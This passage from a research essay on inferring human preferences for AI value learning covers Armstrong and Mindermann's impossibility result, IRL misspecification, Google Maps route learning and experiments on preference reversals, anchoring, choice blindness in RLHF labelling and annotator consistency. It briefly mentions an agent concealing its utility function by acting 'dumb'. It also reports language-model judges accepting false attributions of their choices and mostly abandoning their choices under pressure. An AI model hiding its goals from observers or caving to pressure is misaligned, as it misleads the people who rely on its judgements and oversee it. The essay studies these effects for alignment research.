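To compare such pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Adding one short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, turns any pair that fits Ana into a program for her behaviour. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour. Each of the three pairs in the table consists of that program plus a few lines. If Ana's behaviour takes a million bits to describe and the extra instructions in each case take a hundred, every compatible pair needs at least 999,900 bits,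 and the degenerate ones need only about 1,000,100.

The same reasoning applies to the pair that describes Ana correctly. If we reverse the sign of her reward function and make the planner pursue the opposite of the reward function it is given, the two reversals cancel and her behaviour is unchanged. The program grows by little more than two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what Ana wants from its opposite.

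Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. Their reasons are plausible but informal. A sensible account of Ana's planner must specify the size of each of her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate and why the effect is smaller for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, so an account of Ana's mistakes would also contain information about whoever wrote it. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and even one person's answers can change with the order of the questions.

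The formal results depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, and this assumption is hard to object to. Penalising programs that take long to run doesn't make simplicity favour the sensible pair either. Even if their conjecture is false, Ana's reward function and its negative remain tied.

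### Which assumptions do the work

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the assumptions people share about one another do not come from observation alone, and call them normative assumptions. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that statements about what is do not by themselves imply what ought to be.

Fairly weak assumptions can rule out some of the candidates. If Ana does better than chance at getting what she wants, the anti-greedy reading is false, and so is any account that reverses the signs of a sensible one. The indifferent reading is also false, because someone who wants nothing can't do better than chance. The greedy reading survives, since it implies that she does perfectly. An observer might exclude it by assuming that people sometimes err, or that they care about outcomes such as a good coffee rather than about following a rule for its own sake. Most people would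 accept all of these assumptions about Ana, but they don't determine how often she errs or when.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorts attempts to model the planner more fully into two groups, those that add detail by hand and those that learn the planner from data. Owain Evans and co-workers took the first approach, inferring people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead or giving too much weight to the present. Armstrong and Mindermann consider one method for learning the planner promising. It starts from softmax choice and adapts to fit someone who is systematically irrational, but it works only if the person is already fairly close to a softmax chooser. Researchers can also train a planner on tasks whose reward they know, such as winning at chess, but then they have to assume that people make similar mistakes in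 tasks whose reward they don't know, such as choosing a café.

Getting the planner nearly right may not be enough to infer the reward accurately. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, work out exactly how far behaviour may depart from an assumed planner before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given limit. They find that very mild departures can lead to very large errors. Suppose Ana follows the softmax rule with β = 1 and dislikes decaf so much that she would order it only once in 100,000 mornings, which implies a gap of about 11.5 between ordinary coffee and decaf. If the barista mishears her once in a thousand mornings, an observer who takes the orders at face value infers a gap of 6.9. The orders differ from the rule's prediction by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the estimate is 40% too low.

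One way to limit the damage is not to insist on a single answer. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, applies revealed preference theory to radars that adapt to their targets. He recommends keeping every utility function that is consistent with the observations and basing forecasts on the whole set. (He also discusses how a radar might conceal its utility function by deliberately acting "dumb", a possibility that anyone studying people who know they are being watched should bear in mind.)

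Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do something similar for people who make mistakes. They require only an upper limit on how much reward each person loses through mistakes, not a model of the mistakes themselves. Suppose the rewards for the two cafés are positive and sum to 1, and that Ana, who goes to A 75% of the time, loses at most 0.1 on average. Then A's reward can exceed B's by at most 0.4, since otherwise her visits to B would lose her more than 0.1 on average. By the same reasoning, B's reward can exceed A's by at most 0.13. Adding Ben, who has the same tastes, goes to A 95% of the time and loses at most 0.05, reduces the second limit to 0.05. Each new person can only shrink the set of possible rewards. With enough variety among them, the method can come close to the right set even if none of them behaves nearly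 optimally.

Indifference always stays in the set, because someone who doesn't care which café she visits can't make a mistake. Kim and colleagues therefore need extra conditions to choose a useful reward. They also assume that everyone in the data shares the same true reward, which is more plausible for a robot's task than for people's tastes. Setting the limits also requires part of the knowledge the observer set out to learn. To know that Ana loses at most 0.1, someone must already have an idea of how well she does by her own standards.

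### Watching someone who is still finding out

So far Ana has known what she likes. When she moves to a new city, she has to find out, and for a while her choices are a poor guide to her tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer in this situation, when the observer sees where Ana goes but not how much she likes each coffee.

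One of the two kinds of learner is the no-regret learner, who may learn in any way as long as her average loss per round, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. Her total loss over T rounds is at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a very simple observer does almost as well as she does. Each morning it predicts that the best café is the one Ana visited the day before. Its first guess adds at most 1 to its total error. After that, its error each morning equals Ana's loss the morning before, so its total error is at most 1 + f(T). If f(T) is √T, the total error is at most 11 over 100 mornings, or 0.11 per morning, and at most 101 over 10,000 mornings, or about 0.01 per morning.

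This error measures only whether the observer picks the right café. The observer can't learn how much Ana prefers it, because if she always chooses perfectly, her choices give no evidence about the options she rejects. Suppose she goes to A every morning from the start. She has no regret whether A is worth 1 to her and B is worth 0, or both are worth 0.5. Whatever the observer guesses, in one of these cases it is wrong by at least 0.35 per morning on average (measured as the distance between the guessed and true pairs of values), however long it watches.

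The other kind of learner makes softmax choices based on her current estimates, which converge on the true rewards. She still visits the worse café now and then, so the observer can infer how much worse it is from how rarely she goes. The observer counts her visits, takes the logarithm of each café's share and subtracts the average of these logarithms. With shares of 75% and 25% and β = 1, this gives 0.55 for A and −0.55 for B, and the familiar gap of 1.10. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error tends to zero if Ana learns quickly enough, but the guarantee is weaker when she rarely visits one of the cafés.

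The formula is the trivial estimator shifted by a constant. It recovers the true rewards here because the theory assumes that Ana's visits to B follow the softmax rule with a known β. If she instead goes to B because a friend works there on Fridays, the calculation still gives 1.10. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of learner captures the limits of human reasoning.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that observes a person and helps them choose among options with unknown rewards, which only the person experiences. It finds that people who do better on their own don't always do better with help, because the robot may learn little about the rewards from watching a good strategy.

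Suppose 70% of café A's coffees are good and 50% of café B's. Ana could try each café ten times and settle on the one that did better. In the long run about 66% of her coffees would be good, since she would choose correctly about four times in five. Or she could return to a café after a good cup and switch after a bad one, which gives her only 62.5% but lets an assistant infer the quality of each cup from her next choice. After watching for long enough, the assistant can send her to A every time, and she gets 70%. If she tests both cafés and settles, the assistant sees only which one she picked, so it can't correct her when she picks the wrong one.

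Chan and colleagues consider only repeated choices from a fixed menu and assume a particular kind of learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow earlier choices to affect later options and assume less about how the person learns. But Chan and colleagues' robot can act on what it infers, which gives people a reason to make informative choices.

Both theories assume that Ana's true reward for each café exists before she tastes anything and that she gradually discovers it. But some of the agents in the previous section came to prefer whatever they had encountered most. If Ana forms her tastes that way, her choices may settle just as smoothly, even though she had no existing values to discover. An observer would see the same convergence in either case, and would be wrong to conclude from it that she would have developed the same tastes in a different city.

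### Does the derived view escape?

If preferences come from a process such as active inference, an observer might hope to infer that process instead of a reward function. Shin and colleagues tried this with simulated experts. In their method, the reward at each step has two parts: the logarithm of the probability that the agent's prior preferences assign to the next observation, and a term for the information gained. To estimate the prior preferences, they trained a network on 5,000 pairs of successive observations to predict what an expert would observe next.

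Training an agent to prefer what an expert would see next works better than telling it to prefer its final goal at every step. In MountainCar, a standard test, a weak car has to reverse up one slope to gain enough speed to reach a flag on the other. An agent that always prefers to be nearer the flag learns very little, while one that prefers what the expert would see next learns to reverse. The information term made no significant difference, and in a pole-balancing task the agents learned faster at first without it.

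Shin and colleagues' method gives a unique answer only by choosing one member of the set of rewards that fit, although they conclude that it frees inverse reinforcement learning from its ambiguity. If each action leads to a different next observation, the probability that an expert sees a given observation next equals the probability that the expert takes the action that leads to it. The logarithm of the prior preference is then the trivial estimator again, and it has the same weakness as the reward that attached to Ana's tram. If the car had a stronger engine, an agent that wanted to reach the flag could drive straight up, but one that wanted to see what the old expert saw would still have a reason to reverse. In keeping with this, copying the experts' actions without any reward worked about as well as Shin and colleagues' method in MountainCar and better in the pole-balancing task.

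A softmax turns any reward function over outcomes into a prior preference, so the logarithm of that preference can replace the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore applies unchanged. Expected free energy is one possible planner, and it takes the prior preferences as input.

If active inference is true, an observer who sees Ana try the unknown café B in the earlier example can rule out preferred odds of good to bad coffee above about 32 to 1. But someone who cares only about good coffee and has many mornings ahead of her will also try café B, however strong her preference is. The inference is therefore valid only if Ana minimises expected free energy. That is an assumption about her planner, and her visit to B can't establish it because both theories predict the visit.

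### What evidence about mechanism could add

The derived view gives researchers a reason to look inside the agent, because two accounts that predict the same behaviour may differ there. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with two short programs for the poker player Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls the bet if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both call in the hand they describe, but Alice is clearly trying to win money under the first program and to lose it to Bob under the second.

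The difference is clear only because the programs' variables have readable names, such as one for the probability of winning, and brains have no such labels. Suppose a neuroscientist finds a signal in Ana's brain that is higher for café A than for café B, and learns that raising it for B makes her go there. That would be strong evidence against the indifferent reading, in which nothing she values affects her choice. It wouldn't exclude the anti-greedy reading, because someone could call the signal "dread" and say that she always picks what she dreads most.

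To settle that, the researcher would have to find out what else the signal does. If it rises when Ana eats while hungry, falls when she hurts herself, and makes her repeat whatever came before it, it would be absurd to call it dread. The researcher must still assume that a signal with this role reflects what Ana wants, but that is far easier to accept than an assumption about how often she errs.

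Such a signal could also show which reading of the softmax rule applies. If it favours B on the mornings she goes to B, she is responding to her mood, and an assistant should leave her alone. If it still favours A on those mornings, her visit to B is more likely to be a slip.

### Where a fixed reward works

Inverse reinforcement learning has nonetheless succeeded on a very large scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learns which routes travellers prefer from the routes they take. According to Rawat and Rust, it fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, capturing how people trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24% worldwide.

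Route choice avoids most of the difficulties above. Each turn leads to a known street, so the system doesn't have to infer how actions lead to outcomes. It recommends routes on the same roads its data came from, so it matters little whether the reward attaches to a street or to what lies at the end of it. The engineers still had to choose a planner. They found that simple deterministic planners needed little compute, but that planners that allow for randomness were more robust, though they needed more. Their method lets them set how many steps ahead to use the more compute-intensive kind.

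Fitted rewards sometimes predict behaviour under new conditions too. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin, who estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment and used it to predict accurately how the treated group would behave. That is better evidence for stable preferences than a close fit to the original data, because the estimated preferences still predicted behaviour after the treatment changed the conditions. But it supports stability only across that particular change. Rawat and Rust expect a car whose reward function was estimated from city driving to do badly in the countryside if the estimate mixed up what drivers want with how city traffic behaves.

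## Experiments on whether people retrieve or construct preferences

Most methods for inferring a reward function start from choices. If those choices reveal a preference the person already had, other questions about the same options should reveal it too. For example, someone who would rather play one bet than another should also put a higher price on it. Around 1970, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found pairs of bets for which people often choose one but put a higher price on the other.

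### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired a safe bet with a long shot of about the same expected value, which is the average payoff over many plays. One typical pair was:

| | Chance of winning | Amount to win | Amount to lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
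| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They had chosen the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they asked more for the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they asked more for the safe bet only 6% of the time.

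Random slips explain the reversals poorly. Suppose each student truly prefers one bet in every pair but sometimes reports the wrong one, at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to solve for p, the share of cases in which the student truly prefers the safe bet, and got p(1 − p) = 0.295. No value of p satisfies this, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. At the nearest value, p = ½, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all responses. The calculation assumes that slips are equally likely for every pair, so it doesn't rule out every theory of error. But the students also rated how strongly they preferred the bets they chose, and the ratings were no lower for choices they later reversed.

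Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people use the information differently in the two tasks. To price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. A choice between two bets provides no such starting point. The second experiment, with 66 students and 49 pairs, supports this account. The difference between the possible losses predicted students' choices but not their prices, and the ratio between the possible wins predicted their prices but not their choices. These students named the most they would pay for a bet rather than the least they would accept. That stopped them from overpricing long shots, and reversals fell to 51% of safe-bet choices.

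In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. They went through all the questions three times, and before each final answer the experimenter reminded them of their earlier ones. Reversals still followed 56% of safe-bet choices. A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic records one student who chose the safe bet all three times but priced the long shot higher each time. He priced the safe bet at 400 points every time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

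Someone could exploit such answers by selling this student the long shot for 550 points, swapping it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buying that back for 400. He would then own neither bet and have 150 fewer points, and the cycle could start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students and urged them to resolve their inconsistencies. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about this "money pump". Two refused, insisting that their answers showed how they really felt.

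Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the effect outside the student population, among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that weak incentives or some other flaw in the psychologists' methods caused the reversals. In 1979 they published experiments with real money at stake, designed to rule out such explanations, and the reversals persisted.

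An observer who fitted a utility function to this student's choices would rank the safe bet higher, and one who used the prices he gave would rank the long shot higher. Collecting more choices or prices would only make each observer more confident in that ranking.

### What would tell noise from construction

A person can give inconsistent answers even if she has a stable preference. She can also do so because she constructs a preference from considerations that matter to her, or because she has no preference and answers anyway. These possibilities predict different results when a researcher repeats or changes a question.

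| What lies behind the answers | If the researcher repeats the question | If the researcher changes the wording or method |
|---|---|---|
| A stable preference plus noise | Answers scatter around the same average, and scatter more for close calls | The average stays where it was |
| Construction from real considerations | Answers hold while the same considerations come to mind | The average moves towards whatever the new version makes salient |
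| No preference | Answers have little to do with the options | Irrelevant cues can decide the answer |

If Ana's answers about two cafés are noisy, asking her more often and averaging will help. If she constructs her answers, averaging gives a precise answer to one version of the question, and someone still has to decide whether that is the right version. If she has no preference, the average reflects only the cues.

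Preference reversals fit the middle row best. The odds and the prize are both good reasons to want a bet, and how people are asked affects how much weight they give each.

### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

Irrelevant information can influence people's answers. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes six experiments with arbitrary "anchors", numbers that people consider before they state a value. In the best-known experiment, students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, said whether they would pay that many dollars for each of several products, and then stated the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a fine wine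 than for an ordinary one.

Viewed alone, one student's prices would look normal, because they rise with quality as they would if they came from stable tastes. They could easily pass a revealed preference test. Ariely and colleagues conclude that demand curves estimated from market data need not reveal what consumers truly prefer, in any sense that matters for judging what is good for them. MIT Media Lab's project page for *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes the first decision as an imprint, after which a valuation that was easy to move becomes largely fixed.

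The anchor changes some preferences but not others. A student who would pay $56 for the keyboard prefers it to $30 in cash, while a student who would pay only $16 prefers the cash. This difference appears to come from the digits they were anchored on, but both students prefer the keyboard to the trackball. A value learner could use either student's prices to choose well between products, but not to decide how much of the student's money to spend.

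The size of these effects is uncertain. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the manipulation and found very weak effects with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. Arbitrary anchoring of prices is therefore a less secure general finding than preference reversals.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, go further and argue that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad, even after trying a sample of it. In one study, the researchers asked some students about paying to hear a professor read poetry and others about being paid to listen. The first group then offered money to attend, and the second demanded it. The students were close to having no preference, since the opening question decided whether they treated the poetry as a treat or a chore. Their answers were consistent only in that both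 groups named larger sums for longer readings.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues tested whether people keep track of their own choices. They showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials they used sleight of hand to substitute the other face. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reports that participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and that they gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. Johansson's team calls this choice blindness. In a later experiment on moral attitudes, participants noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

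The result is strong evidence against trusting people's explanations of their choices. It is weaker evidence that they had no preference. A participant might like one of two similar faces slightly better, forget which it was, and then find something to say about the face in front of her. To find out whether she had a preference, a researcher would need to offer her the same pair again without the trick. (Even that has a complication, because people sometimes come to favour what they wrongly believe they chose.)

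Wu adapted the experiment to RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. On four trials, the page that asked them to justify their choice showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as the one they had selected. That page did not show the two answers side by side. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

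In one case, a participant preferred an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised that answer as specific and accurate. Such cases were a minority. Wu classified all 200 justifications by which answer they seemed to be about.

| What the justification matched | Number | Share |
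|---|---|---|
| The answer on the page, which the participant had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| The answer the participant had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Neither, only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |
| The participant pointed out the swap | 18 | 9% |

When the swap went undetected, more of the justifications fit the original choice than the substitute. This suggests some participants still had in mind what they had liked, even though they didn't object. Language models did the initial sorting, so the exact counts are less certain.

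Wu argues that undetected swaps put corrupted labels into training, but in an ordinary annotation task the platform records the label when the person clicks, and nobody swaps it afterwards. The participants' clicks may have accurately recorded what they preferred at that moment. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, not much better than chance. But that measures disagreement between people, and someone can hold a stable preference that other people don't share.

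### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators, so Wu also tested fifteen of them, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. Wu then used a script to attribute the opposite choice to the model and ask it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

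The models could still read their earlier reasoning, so they may have corrected the mistake just by looking it up. Wu therefore repeated the test with only a label in place of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also accepted the false attribution significantly more often. This increase is not typical of language models, though, since six others still rejected the false attribution almost every time and one accepted it less often than before.

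Open pressure had a much bigger effect. When the script correctly stated the model's choice but said the other answer was much better and the model should reconsider, the median model abandoned its choice 91% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error spoiled the condition for two others. Neither test shows whether a model would make the same choice in a fresh conversation, which is what a developer collecting labels would most want to know.

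### How much a reward model notices

In the last experiment, Wu took about 160,000 comparisons from a public dataset, flipped a known share of the labels at random, and trained two reward models on them. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

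The Bradley-Terry model explains much of this. If annotators pick one answer over another three times in four, the gap between the two scores is 1.10. Flipping 23% of the labels at random lowers the win rate to about 63.5% and halves the gap to 0.55. Accuracy is unaffected because the same answer still wins most comparisons. However, random flips shrink strong preferences by a larger factor than weak ones. Halving every gap would be harmless because the scale is a convention, but an answer that wins 99% of its comparisons has a gap of 4.6, which the same flips reduce to about 1.2. The reward model would then greatly underestimate how much worse some answers are than others.

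To see whether this matters in use, Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to the same prompt and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50%, as it had to, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. But a reward model can still learn a preference when annotators have none. The model trained on the 50% labels tended to rank longer answers higher, and the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it chose from more answers.

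Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping the clearest comparisons did little damage, while flipping the closest ones nearly destroyed the signal. Wu takes this as a warning about constructed preferences, which are most likely in close cases. But an annotator with no preference in a close case will still pick the usual winner about half the time, whereas Wu made all the flipped labels wrong. The experiment measures the effect of a given amount of corruption but doesn't estimate how much occurs in practice.

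### The same person, the same answer

Estimating that amount requires people to rate the same thing more than once. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched for such cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which one person rated identical answers from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and they sorted these cases into four types.

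| Type of response | What it is | An example and its scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A rating with no preference behind it | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement assembled from whatever is salient | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A misreading or a confusing task | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
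| Genuine preference | A real attitude, here still unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 |

All 44 cases in the table were selected because they were inconsistent, so the counts don't measure how common each type is among ratings in general. The sorting also depended heavily on content. Ghafouri and colleagues classified a case as a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible preference about the exchange, which largely explains why all 18 cases of generic small talk were classified this way. They acknowledge that the ratings alone can't distinguish a non-attitude from a very unstable constructed preference.

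Even the greeting's scores may have a less drastic explanation. PRISM participants usually saw several models' replies to their opening message together. The same greeting might deserve a low score beside a livelier one and a high score beside a rude one, just as Sen's dinner guest treats an apple differently when it is the last one left.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for dataset builders: repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of its options, and comparing a person's ratings of related items. Repeating 5% of the items would add only about 5% to the cost. None of these checks would catch an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "kind", because that annotator's answers are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues do not consider every inconsistency a defect. They regard training on a weak preference, such as an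 answer someone picks in 75% of contexts, as defensible if the variation comes from legitimate considerations.

### Different words for the same request

The rewording check was tried on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system would be. Three pairs of requests seemed to differ only in wording.

| Pair of requests | Average rating of each version | Ratings within 15 points | Ratings over 30 points apart |
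|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89% | 5% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63% | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58% | 24% |

The first pair is good evidence of stable judgement, since nearly everyone saw that the questions were harmless and the wording made no difference. In each of the other two pairs, about a quarter of people changed their ratings by more than 30 points. For the app, increases and decreases cancelled out, as they would if people had stable but noisy views about a borderline case. For the reactor, people rated one version 15 points more alarming than the other on average. Noise alone wouldn't produce a shared shift of that size, so this pair is the better evidence of construction. However, the two reactor requests may not be equivalent, because someone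 might reasonably think that a request to ignore alarms is worse than one to suppress an automatic shutdown.

Removing inconsistent annotators seems to flip the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for about 11% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, rather than the 18.6% that Ghafouri and colleagues claim. Their appendix describes a simulation that drew five annotators at a time. The verdict flipped for 17 prompts when it used only the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when it used only the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure seems to combine the two counts, but only the first measures the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. Similarly, the reported 13-point change in average ratings is the difference between the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall average by only about half as much.

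Ghafouri and colleagues also use "inconsistent" in an unusual sense. They measured how much each person's ratings varied among different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, and compared this with the variation among prompts drawn at random from everything the person had rated. Nobody rated the same prompt twice. Suppose Ana rates five privacy prompts 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90 because some are harmless and others are dangerous. She would count as less consistent than someone with a similar overall spread who rated all five at 70. The less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements lean towards permissiveness. But filtering out people like Ana might remove those who read the prompts most carefully.

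### Who should get the kidney

A better test of stability gives people the same hard choice many times. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, including the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list and how many children depended on them. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the patients' positions shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

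On average, people departed from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would depart from her most common answer 34% of the time over six presentations and 38% over ten. So most people weren't guessing, though an average of 20% could include a few who were.

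A rate of 20% doesn't rule out a stable preference either. A softmax chooser whose values never change picks the worse option 20% of the time if the utility gap is 1.39. Keswani and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often in scenarios that were difficult for them, and when they took longer to decide. They treat this as a sign that the instability is more than random noise, but a stable preference with noise predicts the same pattern, because close calls should be both slow and error-prone.

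To look for deeper changes, they fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. They then split people at the median by how steady their answers were, and again by how well their models' predictions matched between sessions.

| | Models agree between sessions | Models disagree between sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers | 147 people | 49 people |
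| Unsteady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people in the bottom left look most like people with stable preferences who give noisy answers. They weighed many features and changed their minds about particular patients, but kept roughly the same overall policy. People in the top row relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or got tired and taken a shortcut. Their choices fit both explanations.

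The 153 people in the bottom right are the hardest to interpret. A model fitted to 60 noisy answers will vary from session to session even if the person's values don't, so some of these people may belong with the 55. But models trained on one of this group's sessions usually predicted later sessions less accurately the further ahead they were, which constant noise can't explain. Either these people's values drifted or their later answers became more careless. Training on the last session and predicting the earlier ones would help to separate the two, because drift should make errors grow in both directions, while growing carelessness should not.

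Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow some of these changes, such as those that come from thinking more about fairness, and ignore others, such as those caused by tiredness. They conclude that researchers often can't tell from choices alone why a preference changed, and need to ask people for their reasons. Choice blindness is a reason to be careful with the answers.

### The case that people discover their preferences

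After failing to eliminate preference reversals, Plott defended rational choice in a different way with the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He suggested that people have consistent preferences but don't immediately know how to express them in an unfamiliar setting. Their first answers are impulsive, but with practice, feedback and something at stake, their choices come to reflect what they wanted all along. On this view, the way students price unfamiliar gambles for the first time reveals little about how people buy groceries.

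The best support for the view that people retrieve their preferences comes from experiments that give them a chance to learn. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu ran the money pump on people who reversed their preferences, and the reversals fell sharply after a few losing rounds. Traders in a market can also lose money by choosing inconsistently. Plott, in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, concedes that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, but keeps it because no rival explains bidding, speculation and other group behaviour as well. That is a good reason for an economist to keep using the theory, but markets can be orderly even when some traders choose inconsistently.

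People who lose money through inconsistency also have a reason to become consistent, whether or not they discover an underlying preference. A student can escape the money pump by lowering his price for the long shot or by choosing it over the safe bet. If he is discovering a preference, he should end up with the same ranking wherever he started, and two groups who began with different anchors should come to agree as they gain experience. Ariely and colleagues report that experience with a good did not reduce the effect of the anchor, which counts against Plott's hypothesis for those goods. But later replications found weak anchoring effects, which leave less for experience to correct.

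Measurements of people's attitudes to risk give more direct evidence of stability. In a study published in 2017, Renato Frey and co-workers gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk taking and retested 109 of those adults six months later. A general factor, based mainly on people's own accounts of their willingness to take risks, was highly stable between the two tests and was related to real behaviour such as smoking. Something fairly lasting in people probably shaped their answers both times, whether a stored preference or a stable set of considerations from which they constructed similar attitudes.

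People's descriptions of themselves were only weakly related to how they behaved in tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The stable attitude is therefore broad. It could help an assistant judge whether Ana would enjoy rock climbing or want to put her savings into shares, but it would be a poor guide to whether she would choose the safer or the riskier lottery.

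## Experiments on uncertainty as a source of preferences

Worley suggested that people may construct their preferences from the reduction of uncertainty. Experiments bear on three more specific versions of that idea. People may value information for its own sake. Uncertainty about what the options are worth may distort their choices. Or people may start without a settled value for an option and create one by thinking until they are sure enough to choose.

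To be the origin of preferences, uncertainty would have to explain why someone wants one outcome rather than another. It can affect choices without doing so. If Ana goes to the worse café because she can't compare the menus properly, uncertainty affects how her preference shows up in her choice, but her liking for good coffee comes from somewhere else.

### Choosing information that changes nothing

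Gershman discusses a 1974 experiment in which Kendall offered pigeons two options. One turned on a white light and always led to food. The other led to food only half the time, but a green light signalled that food was coming and a red light signalled that it was not. The pigeons preferred the second option, although it gave them half as much food and they could not act on the early information. When the coloured lights no longer predicted food, the pigeons strongly preferred the option that always gave food.

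| Option | Chance of food | Uncertainty about food | Pigeons' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food half the time, lights predict it | 50% | Ends when the light comes on | First |
| Food every time | 100% | None | Second |
| Food half the time, lights predict nothing | 50% | Lasts until the food is due | Last |

The ranking in the table fits a pigeon that wants food and also likes to find out early whether it will get any. Such a bird accepts less food for an early answer, but not for a late one. A pigeon that simply disliked uncertainty would put the sure option first, because it contains none. A pigeon that wanted to gain as much information as possible would not match the table either. Both uncertain options end with the bird knowing whether it got fed, a gain of ln 2, or 0.693, so it would have no reason to care whether the lights predicted anything.

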